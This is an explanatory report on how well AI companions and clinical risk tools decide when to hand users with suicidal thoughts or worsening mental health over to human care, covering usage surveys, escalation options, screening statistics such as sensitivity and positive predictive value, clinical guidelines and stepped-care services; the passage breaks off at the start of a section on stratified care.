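# How well AI companions judge when to hand a user over to human care

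## The hand-over decision and how it is measured

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person talks to for company or emotional support, whether or not its makers built it for that. Some users tell their AI companion about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or a worsening illness, and at some point a human should take over, such as a friend, a crisis counsellor, a doctor or, in an extreme case, an ambulance crew. A hand-over is any step that moves the user from the chatbot towards such help. Taking that step for someone who did not need it is a false alarm, and failing to take it for someone who did is a missed case.

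Clinicians make the same decision every day, but with more information. According to the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), they draw on tone of voice, facial expression, body language and the patient's history. Most chatbots have only the user's words.

### Which chatbots, and who confides in them

Companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika offer a persona that behaves like a person, so that users can form a relationship with it. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* defines companion AI in much the same way. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are meant for search, writing and work, but people also turn to them for support. Dedicated mental-health agents are designed to help with stress, low mood or a diagnosed condition. The best known was Woebot, which interpreted what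 users typed and then followed fixed rules to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment.

In the US, by contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats mental illness, and all other software falls under the Federal Trade Commission's lighter consumer rules (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026, *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*). Wright (2025), in *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, told an FDA committee that the American Psychological Association knew of no AI chatbot with clearance at that time. Cooper and colleagues report that Woebot shut down while seeking clearance, partly because the FDA had not worked out how to regulate such a product and partly because competitors built on large language models did not apply.

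How a chatbot responds when a user discloses a crisis seems to depend partly on the kind of product it is. Ryan Brewster, a physician in Boston, and colleagues simulated teenagers in crisis in 75 conversations with 25 chatbots, 15 of them companion platforms. All the general chatbots had a content policy on self-harm, compared with 46.7% of the companion ones, according to HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* (2025). The companion chatbots also did worse on all five measures of their replies, though the general ones failed to point users to a helpline or similar resource in about a quarter of conversations, as Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports. With only three conversations per chatbot, the ranking of the two groups is more reliable than the exact rates.

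Most people who confide in a chatbot probably use a general-purpose one, because these have far more users. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults by the polling organisation Pew Research Center. In February 2026, 44% used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI. One adult in ten used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of adults under 30 used them for emotional support, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over.

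Other surveys find higher rates, largely because they ask different questions of different groups. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had sought emotional support, coping advice or other mental-health help from it, as had almost half of those in severe distress. The comparable Pew figure, among chatbot users only, is 20%. Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, found that 35% of 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI for their mental-health concerns at least weekly, but the respondents came from a commercial online panel and do not represent the country.

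In November 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). The 2025 figure is about the same as the share who had received counselling from a professional. Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026) reports a figure of nearly 3% for adolescents in England, with markedly higher use among vulnerable young people. The American survey asked a broad question and included people up to age 21, so differences between the surveys may explain some of the gap.

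RAND found that 63% of the young people who had sought such advice had told nobody. If one of them gets worse, there may be no parent or doctor who knows about the conversations, and the chatbot's response may be the only chance of a hand-over.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the most widely cited source on how often users talk to ChatGPT about suicide. It estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Cooper and colleagues put the number who talk to ChatGPT about suicide at over a million a week. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

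These estimates are rough. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect, that small changes in method can shift the estimates a good deal, and that they might change materially. They are also based only on what people typed, so the 0.15% leaves out users who were suicidal but wrote about something else. Nor does it measure how many of the people it includes went on to hurt themselves.

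### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Suppose a man tells an AI companion that his family would be better off without him and that he has written each of them a letter. Responding well involves four separate tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

One task is to recognise the risk he is expressing now. Clinicians call thoughts of ending one's life suicidal ideation, which ranges from a passing wish to be dead to a plan with intent. The companion has to recognise that his message falls within that range, and roughly where. Researchers can check its answer straight away by showing the message to clinicians. OpenAI's 0.15% is a figure of this kind.

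Predicting whether a user will attempt suicide in the next week or year is a different task from interpreting their messages, and the prediction can only be checked later. Many people who express severe ideation never make an attempt, and some people attempt suicide without having told anyone, so a system could interpret every message correctly and still predict attempts poorly.

Then somebody has to choose the right level of care. An ambulance, a crisis line tonight, an appointment this week and a talk with his brother are all human help, and the right one depends on facts that may not be in the message, such as whether he is alone, whether he already has a therapist and how long the local waiting list is. Users also make this choice for themselves. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK with mental-health conditions who had used chatbots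 for support. The participants found chatbots useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts.

These participants had learned to draw that line from earlier therapy, so other users may not draw it. In Ueda's survey, heavy users rated help from AI and help from human professionals almost equally well, and people with suicidal ideation were more likely to be heavy users. Some of the people who most need a hand-over may therefore see little reason for one.

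The user still has to reach human care. They have to be willing to call, the number has to work where they live, and somebody has to answer. Even when a chatbot names the right service and words the referral well, the user may still close the window without calling.

Published scores often measure less of the hand-over than they appear to. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behaviour in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. That score is based on the text of the replies. It shows whether the model detected the problem and answered well by OpenAI's standard, but not whether anyone in that position would have reached a human being.

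### The ladder of hand-over steps

A system that has noticed risk can do more than one thing about it. The options form a ladder, from the least intrusive to the most:

1. Ask a direct question, such as whether the person is thinking about suicide. Strictly this comes before a hand-over, since its use is to find out whether one is needed.
2. Name a helpline. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the US, to Samaritans in the UK, and to an international directory elsewhere.
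3. Urge contact with someone the person trusts, such as a friend, a relative or their own doctor.
4. Pass the conversation to a human reviewer, who works for the company and decides whether to go further.
5. Alert a contact. For teenagers with linked accounts this means a parent, whom OpenAI notifies by email, text message and phone alert unless the parent has opted out; adults can nominate someone through ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced.
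6. Call emergency services.

The main change comes between urging the user to seek help and human review. Before review, the user decides what happens and nobody else need know. From review onwards, other people learn something the user may have meant to keep private, and an alert or an emergency call can set off events the user cannot stop. Each step therefore needs its own escalation threshold, the level of estimated risk at which a system acts, because a mistaken police visit is more serious than a mistaken helpline number, which most people would find only annoying.

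OpenAI has weighed false alarms against missed danger differently depending on who would be alerted. *Introducing parental controls* says OpenAI will sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, and that this is better than staying silent. In August 2025, by contrast, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. It was still working out when to contact emergency services about teenagers, for instance if a life was in imminent danger and no parent could be reached.

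Critics have mostly said that the lower levels of response do too little. Cooper and colleagues note that a phone number alone seems inadequate when so many people raise suicide each week.

A crisis is also only one reason to hand a user over. Suppose a woman has talked to a chatbot most nights for two months. She has never mentioned suicide, but she sleeps less than she did, has stopped seeing friends, and missed work twice last week. Nothing she has typed on any one night would justify an alarm, but the change from one week to the next is evidence that she needs an appointment with a doctor or therapist rather than a crisis line.

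Cases like hers are probably the more common kind. Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that rates technology for families, tested chatbots on teenage mental health. It objected that good performance on explicit suicide prompts does not cover most mental-health concerns, which are not acute crises. Its testers also saw chatbots miss warning signs scattered through a conversation. OpenAI indirectly acknowledged this gap in 2025, when it was exploring how to connect people with certified therapists before they reach a crisis.

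For some users, the right step is to return to care they already had. Among 511 people in Ueda's survey who had used AI for their mental health and had at some time seen a professional, 28% said they had seen professionals less often since they began using AI. The survey cannot show that AI was the cause, and some of them may have recovered. A chatbot that asks users whether they are seeing anyone about a problem could find that some used to but no longer do.

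### Counting the errors

Researchers compare systems, or settings of one system, by counting how often each kind of error occurs. In a group of 1,000 users, for example, 20 might need a hand-over. An automated test checks all the users' conversations and flags some as possibly showing risk.

| | Need a hand-over | Do not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
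| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people needing help that the test flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people not needing help that the test does not flag, here 882 of 980, or 90%. Even at these rates, a human reviewer who receives the flags sees 114 people, of whom only 16 need help. The share of flagged people who need help, here 14%, is the positive predictive value (PPV).

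The PPV is low because few people in the group needed a hand-over. The proportion of the tested group who need one is the base rate, here 2%. If 200 out of 1,000 people needed a hand-over, the same test would flag 160 of them, along with 80 of the other 800. Its PPV would rise from 14% to 67%, with no change in its sensitivity or specificity.

Overall accuracy is the share of all 1,000 people whom the test sorts correctly. It is close to useless here because a test that never flagged anybody would score 98%, while the test in the table scores 89.8%.

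Software engineers call PPV "precision" and sensitivity "recall". OpenAI uses these terms to describe the trade-off, saying it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. The company compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The effect is far stronger across a whole platform than in a table of 1,000.

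A base rate can vary widely with the group, outcome and period measured. In Ueda's sample, 18.2% of people reported having thought about killing themselves at least sometimes in the past year. OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in one week is 0.15%, more than a hundred times lower, but the two figures are compatible because they measure different outcomes over different periods. The rate also varies among users. People with suicidal ideation had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users of AI for their mental health, after adjustment for age, income, symptoms and other factors. So if a test works equally well for heavy and occasional users, a flag on a heavy user's conversation is more likely to be right.

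A reviewer may also check each flag before anyone is handed over. If the reviewer dismisses 90 of the 98 mistaken flags, only eight people are handed over in error, but a stranger has still read the private conversations of all 98. The reviewer may also wrongly dismiss some of the 16 correct flags, and so miss cases that the test had caught.

These measures assume that we know which column each person belongs in. The later outcome settles this for prediction, but recognition and level of care depend on a clinician's opinion, and clinicians differ. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate model replies in serious mental-health conversations as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were rating replies, not people, so the figure does not apply exactly here. But if experts disagree on about one case in four, a difference of a few points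 in sensitivity between two systems may be due to who labelled the cases.

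## How well clinical tools predict suicide and self-harm

Since the 1960s, researchers have followed patients for months or years to see how often clinical predictions of suicide came true. They have tested interviews, short checklists and, more recently, statistical models that draw on millions of health records. Hospitals usually have far more information about their patients than AI companions have about their users, although companions may be in touch with users much more often. The clinical results therefore give a rough idea of how accurate anyone can expect such predictions to be.

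### How a scale turns answers into a category

The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) is one of the most common tools for assessing suicide risk. Daray, Grendas and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts*, describe its four parts. For the severity of a person's thoughts, the interviewer picks one of five levels:

1. a wish to be dead
2. thoughts of killing oneself, with nothing specific in mind
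3. thoughts that include a method
4. thoughts with some intent to act on them
5. a specific plan, with intent to carry it out

The interviewer then rates the intensity of the worst of these thoughts by how often they come, how long they last, whether the person can control them, what deters the person from acting on them and the reasons behind them. Another part covers actual attempts, attempts that the person broke off or someone else interrupted, and preparations. The last part rates the physical harm that any attempt did or could have done. A shorter version, the screener, keeps only the five levels and the questions about behaviour.

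The man described earlier had written a letter to each member of his family. The letters may count as preparation, which is a serious sign in itself. But he did not mention a method, a plan or any intent to act, so an interviewer would have to ask him about these to determine which of the five levels he had reached.

Asking people about suicide seems to be safe. Daray and colleagues cite research in which high-risk students who answered questions about suicide reported less distress and fewer suicidal thoughts than high-risk students who were not asked.

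A service sorts people's answers into categories by choosing a cut-off. It might send only people with a plan or intent to an emergency department and arrange something less urgent for people with a passing wish to be dead. Daray and colleagues link this use of the scale to fewer unnecessary emergency referrals. However, researchers have used different cut-offs, so "high risk on the C-SSRS" can mean different things in different studies.

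### Why a real association can sort people poorly

People who score higher on the C-SSRS later make more suicide attempts. Daray and colleagues pooled 27 studies and expressed the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. The odds of a later non-fatal attempt were 3.14 times as high for people with suicidal behaviour on record and 2.78 times as high for people with a past attempt. Each step up the five levels of ideation multiplied the odds by 1.46, so a person at the top level would have about 4.5 times the odds of a person at the bottom, if every step has the same effect.

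These figures warrant some caution. Results varied widely between studies, and a statistical check suggested that studies with weaker findings on past behaviour and past attempts had gone unpublished. Kelly Posner, who developed the scale, is a co-author. Only two studies measured deaths, which was too few to pool, but in one of them, a study of 18,684 Swedish adults, C-SSRS scores predicted suicide within a week and within a month.

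Even if the odds ratios are right, they are a poor measure of how well the scale distinguishes people who will attempt suicide from those who won't. If one in 100 people without a warning sign later attempts suicide, an odds ratio of 3 means that about three in 100 people with the sign will. Their risk is roughly three times as high, but about 97 in 100 of them will still not make an attempt.

Sensitivity and specificity are tied to the odds ratio by a formula:

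odds ratio = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] ÷ [(1 − specificity) ÷ specificity]

Many combinations of sensitivity and specificity give the same odds ratio. An odds ratio of 3 fits a test with 75% sensitivity and 50% specificity, one with 43% and 80%, and one with 14% and 95%. The first flags half of the people it should not flag, and the other two miss most of the people they are meant to find. A test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have an odds ratio of 76.

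Daray and colleagues did not pool sensitivity and specificity because the studies followed people for very different lengths of time. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled both for a simpler test, which was whether a person had expressed suicidal ideation when assessed. They combined 71 studies covering 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. The odds ratio was 3.41, close to the C-SSRS figures. Sensitivity was 41% and specificity was 86%.

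About six in ten of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts at the earlier assessment. Outside psychiatric care, in settings such as general practice, the army and prisons, the proportion was nearly eight in ten. Among people who had expressed such thoughts, 1.7% died by suicide over an average follow-up of nine years.

The low sensitivity may partly reflect timing. Most of the studies recorded ideation once, at the start of a follow-up that often lasted years, and suicidal thoughts can come and go quickly. McHugh and colleagues think many of those who died probably developed such thoughts later, but they leave open whether more recent measurements would predict better. An AI companion that someone talks to most nights could detect the thoughts soon after they begin, but only if the person mentions them.

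McHugh and colleagues still see value in clinicians asking about suicidal thoughts, because the answer shows how distressed the person is now, regardless of how well it predicts suicide.

### Four scales on the same patients

Risk scales are hard to compare when each study uses different patients. Steeg, Quinlivan and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* by applying four scales to the same 4,000 visits to English emergency departments after self-harm. They then checked which patients came back after harming themselves again within six months, and which died by suicide.

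The ReACT Self-Harm Rule has four yes-or-no items: self-harm in the past year, living alone or being homeless, cutting as the method, and treatment for a psychiatric disorder. A single yes puts the patient in the higher-risk group. The Manchester Self-Harm Rule has the same format. The SAD PERSONS Scale has ten items. A score of up to four means low risk, five or six means moderate risk, and seven or more means high risk. A modified version gives extra weight to four of the items.

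The table treats a moderate or high rating as a flag.

| Scale | Visits flagged, of 4,000 | Repeats flagged, of 1,133 | Flagged visits followed by a repeat | Suicides rated low risk, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Self-Harm Rule | 3,542 | 1,110 (98%) | 31% | 2 |
| ReACT Self-Harm Rule | 3,272 | 1,070 (94%) | 33% | 4 |
| SAD PERSONS | 1,190 | 352 (31%) | 30% | 12 |
| Modified SAD PERSONS | 419 | 113 (10%) | 27% | 15 |

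Of the 4,000 visits, 28% were followed by repeat self-harm. The Manchester rule flagged nearly all of these, but it flagged 89% of visits overall, and the repeat rate among flagged visits was only 31%. The modified SAD PERSONS Scale did slightly worse than picking patients at random.

Steeg and colleagues also report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises a test's performance across all possible cut-offs. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Manchester and ReACT rules both had an AUC of 0.71, while SAD PERSONS had 0.51 and its modified version 0.49.

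The test may have slightly understated the accuracy of the SAD PERSONS scales. The researchers reconstructed the scores from routine hospital records, and only 2% of visits had complete data for all ten items, so they estimated the rest statistically. Eighteen suicides are also too few to give reliable rates. Still, other researchers reached much the same view of these scales. Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues (2017), in *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk*, reviewed 15 tools for Sweden's health technology agency. None met their fairly low standard of more than 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity. A scale that rates a patient's suicidal thoughts at their worst point came closest, with 80% sensitivity and 78% specificity for death by suicide. That estimate was based on 30 deaths, and the true sensitivity could plausibly have been as low as 61%.

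Clinicians seem to lose little accuracy by relying on their own judgement instead of a scale. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* reports that, in another English study, most scales did no better than the clinician's or the patient's own rating of the risk, and some did considerably worse.

Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people rated high-risk who go on to harm themselves or die by suicide, matters most for a service with few places to offer. In *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, Carter, Milner and colleagues (2018) pooled 70 studies of questionnaires, biological tests and statistically derived scales, and estimated a PPV of 5.5% for suicide and 26.3% for self-harm. In the best-designed studies, the PPV for self-harm fell to 16.1%. About 16.3% of all patients who go to hospital after self-harm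 do it again within a year, so a high-risk rating in those studies gave the clinician almost no new information.

Some of the higher PPVs came from studies with very long follow-ups. A test based on a chemical in spinal fluid had a PPV of 21% for suicide, the highest of any biological test. But those studies were small, and their patients were mostly inpatients with depression. On average, 17% of them died by suicide, compared with the 0.5% that Carter and colleagues would expect in the year after an ordinary psychiatric admission. Following very ill patients for many years raises the PPV of almost any test, because more of them die by suicide.

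### Models built from health records

Machine learning seemed to offer a way past these limits because software can weigh hundreds of facts about a patient. Developers start with past patients' records, including diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital visits, and mark which patients later harmed themselves or died by suicide. The software then searches for combinations of facts that distinguish these patients from the rest. A common method is the random forest, which builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data, and combines their predictions. Ideally, the developers then test the model on patients whose records it has not used. The model gives each new patient a score, and the health service chooses a threshold for flagging patients, often the top 5% of scores.

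*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of such models, with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Cohort studies follow a whole group of patients, whereas case-control studies start with people who have died by suicide or harmed themselves and choose others for comparison.

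| Outcome and study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

In the cohort studies, the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. Most of the people they flagged did neither. The evidence is also weak. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

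The models find groups at much higher risk. In one of the larger studies, Simon and colleagues looked at patients who had seen mental-health specialists in the US. The 5% with the highest scores accounted for 43% of the suicide attempts and 48% of the suicides over the next 90 days, roughly nine times their share of the patients. Yet suicide is so rare that only about three in every 1,000 people flagged died by suicide within 90 days.

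Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than the older scales. That may be a little harsh, because most of the models sorted general or psychiatric patients, while the four English scales sorted people who had all just harmed themselves. Those patients are more alike, so they are harder to sort. Still, the models did not solve the problem that developers hoped they would. Spittal and colleagues also checked the models against 12 standard principles for a medical screening programme. The models fully met one, which is that doctors understand how common the condition is and whom it affects.

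### Why case-control studies flatter a tool

The case-control figures look much better than the rest, and a good deal of the difference comes from the study design. If researchers select 300 people who harmed themselves and 300 who did not, half the group has the outcome, a far higher share than in any clinic. Edgcomb and colleagues, in one of the 53 studies that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, studied 600 children in emergency departments, 47% of whom had harmed themselves. The PPV was 90%. If only 2.1% of the children had harmed themselves, the average rate in the cohort studies, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of about 18%.

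A second problem is that the comparison group may be too easy to tell apart from the people at risk. Cansel and colleagues compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy volunteers, and their model had a PPV of 84%. Clinicians usually need to know which of two distressed patients is in more danger, and those patients will have many of the same diagnoses and prescriptions.

When Spittal and colleagues recalculated the pooled PPVs for self-harm using the base rate from the cohort studies, the case-control studies lost their advantage, at 16% against 17%. Their sensitivity was still much higher, at 82% against 46%. Part of that gap arises because the tools in the case-control studies flagged somewhat more people without the outcome. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was also higher. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the case-control studies compared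 groups that were easier to tell apart. The same caution applies to tests of chatbots on equal numbers of crisis and ordinary messages.

### How the base rate changes what a flag means

The likelihood ratio helps to separate what a test contributes from what the base rate contributes. For a positive result, it is the sensitivity divided by the share of people without the outcome whom the test flags:

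likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

A test with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a likelihood ratio of 10 (0.50 ÷ 0.05), which means it is ten times as likely to flag a person who will have the outcome as a person who will not. Doctors often consider a test clinically useful when its ratio reaches 10. The models that Spittal and colleagues reviewed came close, with pooled ratios from 6.5 to 9.9.

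Bayes' rule combines this number with the base rate. The odds after a flag are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 1,000 people leave hospital after treatment for self-harm and that 20 of them, or 2%, will die by suicide within a year:

1. Before the test, the odds of suicide for any one of them are 20 to 980.
2. A flag multiplies the odds by 10, to 200 to 980.
3. Converted back to a probability, that is 200 ÷ (200 + 980), or 17%.

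Counting people gives the same answer. The test flags 10 of the 20 who will die and 49 of the 980 who will not, and 10 out of 59 is 17%. Spittal and colleagues did this calculation for several groups, always with a likelihood ratio of 10:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
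| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The same test's positive results are almost always wrong for suicide in the general population, but two out of three are right for repeat self-harm. A general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is probably much nearer the top of the table than the bottom. A tool with a PPV of 5% or 17% may still be useful, depending on what happens to the people it flags.

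Even a far more accurate test would produce mostly false alarms. Carter and colleagues describe a calculation by the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny, who imagined a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a group of psychiatric inpatients where 0.5% die by suicide each year, two out of three flags would be false alarms. With 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which Pokorny thought more realistic, 98% of flags would be false alarms.

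Tools have a lower positive predictive value (PPV) over shorter periods, when a hand-over is most urgent, because fewer people harm themselves in that time. About 6.5% of people who leave a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% within four weeks. At the four-week rate, Spittal and colleagues calculate that even a test with a likelihood ratio of 20 would have a PPV of only 30%.

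*Tools to Detect Risk of Death by Suicide* (2022), a review of 30 studies, found that most tools had a likelihood ratio of 2 or less, but the C-SSRS screener reached 10.3 for suicide in the three months after a patient left an emergency department. A tool with a high ratio can still have low sensitivity. Zheng and colleagues' model, one of those Spittal and colleagues reviewed, had a likelihood ratio of 62 for self-harm among US hospital patients. It reached that ratio by flagging very few people, so it caught only 7% of those who later harmed themselves.

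The table also applies the same likelihood ratio to every group, which is only roughly accurate. In the review by McHugh and colleagues, expressing suicidal ideation had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 among psychiatric patients and 5.5 elsewhere, calculated from the pooled sensitivity and specificity. Many psychiatric patients express such thoughts, so doing so distinguishes less sharply between them. The PPV was still far lower outside psychiatric care, at 0.3% compared with 3.9%, because suicide was so much rarer there. A company therefore cannot assume that a likelihood ratio from a hospital study will hold among chatbot users.

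### What guidelines tell clinicians to do

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidelines for the health service in England. Based on this sort of evidence, its current guideline, *Self-harm* (2022), tells clinicians not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. It also tells them not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk for these purposes.

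NHS England, which runs England's health service, has since taken a similar position. According to NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*, its guidance calls fixed risk categories "unacceptable" and notes that clinicians had rated 80% of the mental-health patients who died by suicide as low risk when they last saw them. That is a strong reason not to be reassured by a low rating, but it does not prove that the ratings carried no information. If clinicians had rated 95% of all their patients as low risk, for example, the other 5% would have accounted for 20% of the deaths.

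Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that NICE drew definite conclusions from a review of very little evidence. The later review by Spittal and colleagues partly answers this criticism, since it covered far more studies and found no reason to change the guidelines. However, it was not wholly independent of the guidelines, because Nav Kapur and Gregory Carter, who co-wrote it, had earlier chaired groups that wrote self-harm guidelines in England and in Australia and New Zealand.

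American hospitals have to follow different rules, set out in *National Performance Goals* (2025) by the Joint Commission, a body that accredits them. Since January 2026, a hospital must use a validated tool to screen every patient aged 12 or over whose main reason for care is a behavioural health condition, which includes mental illness and addiction. If the screen is positive, staff must ask directly about suicidal thoughts, plans, intent, past behaviour, and what raises or lowers the person's risk, then record an overall level of risk and a plan to reduce it. A patient who came in for something else but mentions suicidal thoughts must get the same assessment. That patient's position is close to that of somebody who opens a general chatbot for help with an essay and ends up talking about suicide.

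The Joint Commission's *Reducing the Risk for Suicide* justifies screening in healthcare settings on the grounds that many people with suicidal thoughts first look for help there. This conflicts with NICE's advice less than it seems to, because staff use a screening question to find out whether a person is having suicidal thoughts now, and NICE objects to using the answer as a forecast. The two bodies do disagree about the overall risk level, which American staff must record and which NICE considers misleading. Not all American bodies favour screening. Spittal and colleagues cite a 2014 statement in which the US Preventive Services Task Force did not recommend screening for suicide risk in primary care.

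NICE recommends that a mental-health professional talk privately with every patient as soon as possible after self-harm about why it happened and what would help, rather than try to predict their risk. The conversation should cover the person's history, current difficulties that could change, upcoming events and anything that protects them. Spittal and colleagues give examples, including relationship problems, substance use, access to the means of self-harm, an approaching anniversary or court case, and family support. The professional and the patient then write a care plan together, and the patient keeps a copy.

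Carter and colleagues point out that talking treatments based on cognitive behavioural therapy reduce repeat self-harm among hospital patients in general, so a service can offer them without first deciding who is at high risk. They suggest giving priority to short, cheap treatments with few side effects, because 84% of these patients will not harm themselves again within a year.

NICE still expects clinicians to decide who needs help soonest. It advises family doctors to prioritise referral to a mental-health professional if the patient's distress is rising, high or persistent, if self-harm or suicidal intent is increasing, if the patient asks for more help, or if the doctor is worried. Continuing distress among the relatives or carers of a child or adult patient is another reason. Most of these signs concern the person's current needs and how they have changed, and some could show up in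 weeks of conversation with an AI companion.

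## How stepped-care services decide who needs more help

Stepped care is a way of running a mental-health service that relies less on prediction. Staff start most people on short, cheap treatment, measure their symptoms regularly, and offer something more intensive to those who do not improve. NHS Talking Therapies, which treats depression and anxiety across England, works this way and receives more than a million referrals a year. Its staff must repeatedly judge whether a person's current help is still enough. An AI companion has to make the same judgement about users who are struggling but not in crisis.

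### From first assessment to stepping up

*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) describes the English procedure, which starts with a telephone assessment of about 40 minutes covering the patient's problems, history, circumstances and goals. The service does not take people who are at acute risk of suicide or who have psychosis, bipolar disorder or substance dependence, so the later steps apply only to people a clinician has already judged not to be in immediate danger.

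Most patients then begin low-intensity treatment, which is up to eight half-hour sessions of coping skills and guided self-help. High-intensity treatment is up to 20 one-hour sessions with a therapist. Patients with severe impairment or certain conditions, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, can start with high-intensity treatment.

At every session, patients fill in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, by rating how often they have had each of nine symptoms, including suicidal thoughts, in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, so the total ranges from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more suggests clinically significant depression, and a change of at least six points is too large to attribute to random variation.

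In England, patients who still have symptoms after low-intensity treatment can move up. A trial in Hamburg used a more explicit rule, which Brettschneider, Heddaeus and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-effectiveness of guideline-based stepped and collaborative care versus treatment as usual*, describe. The trial included 737 patients with depression, and the programme had four steps:

1. active monitoring
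2. a self-help book, an online programme or therapy by telephone
3. psychotherapy or antidepressants
4. psychotherapy and antidepressants together, in or out of hospital

Family doctors chose the starting step based on severity and the patient's preference, then repeated the PHQ-9 at regular intervals. If the score had not improved by at least 20% since the last contact, the programme recommended moving the patient up a step.

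Suppose the woman described earlier, who sleeps less than she did and has stopped seeing friends, scores 16 and starts an online programme. If she scores 13 at the next contact, she has improved by 19% and should move up. If she scores 12, she has improved by 25% and should stay where she is. The decision can therefore depend on a single point, although the questionnaire cannot reliably detect a change of fewer than six. Some patients will move up or stay put because of noise. That is tolerable here because the doctor will soon repeat the questionnaire, and a patient who is moved up by mistake gets some unneeded therapy.

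Patients in the Hamburg programme were more likely to recover than those receiving usual care. But Brettschneider and colleagues found no significant gain in quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life, and no evidence that the programme was worth its cost. Delgadillo and colleagues cite a review in which stepped care raised the odds of recovery by about 30% compared with usual care.

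Stepped care is meant to correct its own mistakes by moving up patients who start too low, but it can do this only for those who stay. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of people referred to Talking Therapies in 2021–22 left the waiting list before treatment began. In the services that Delgadillo and colleagues studied, about 30% of patients dropped out during treatment. Some of the people who left may have needed intensive therapy from the start but gone before anyone offered it.

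### Choosing the level at the start

Stratified care is meant to avoid that delay. Staff predict at the first assessment how well each patient will do and send those with poor prospects directly to intensive treatment.

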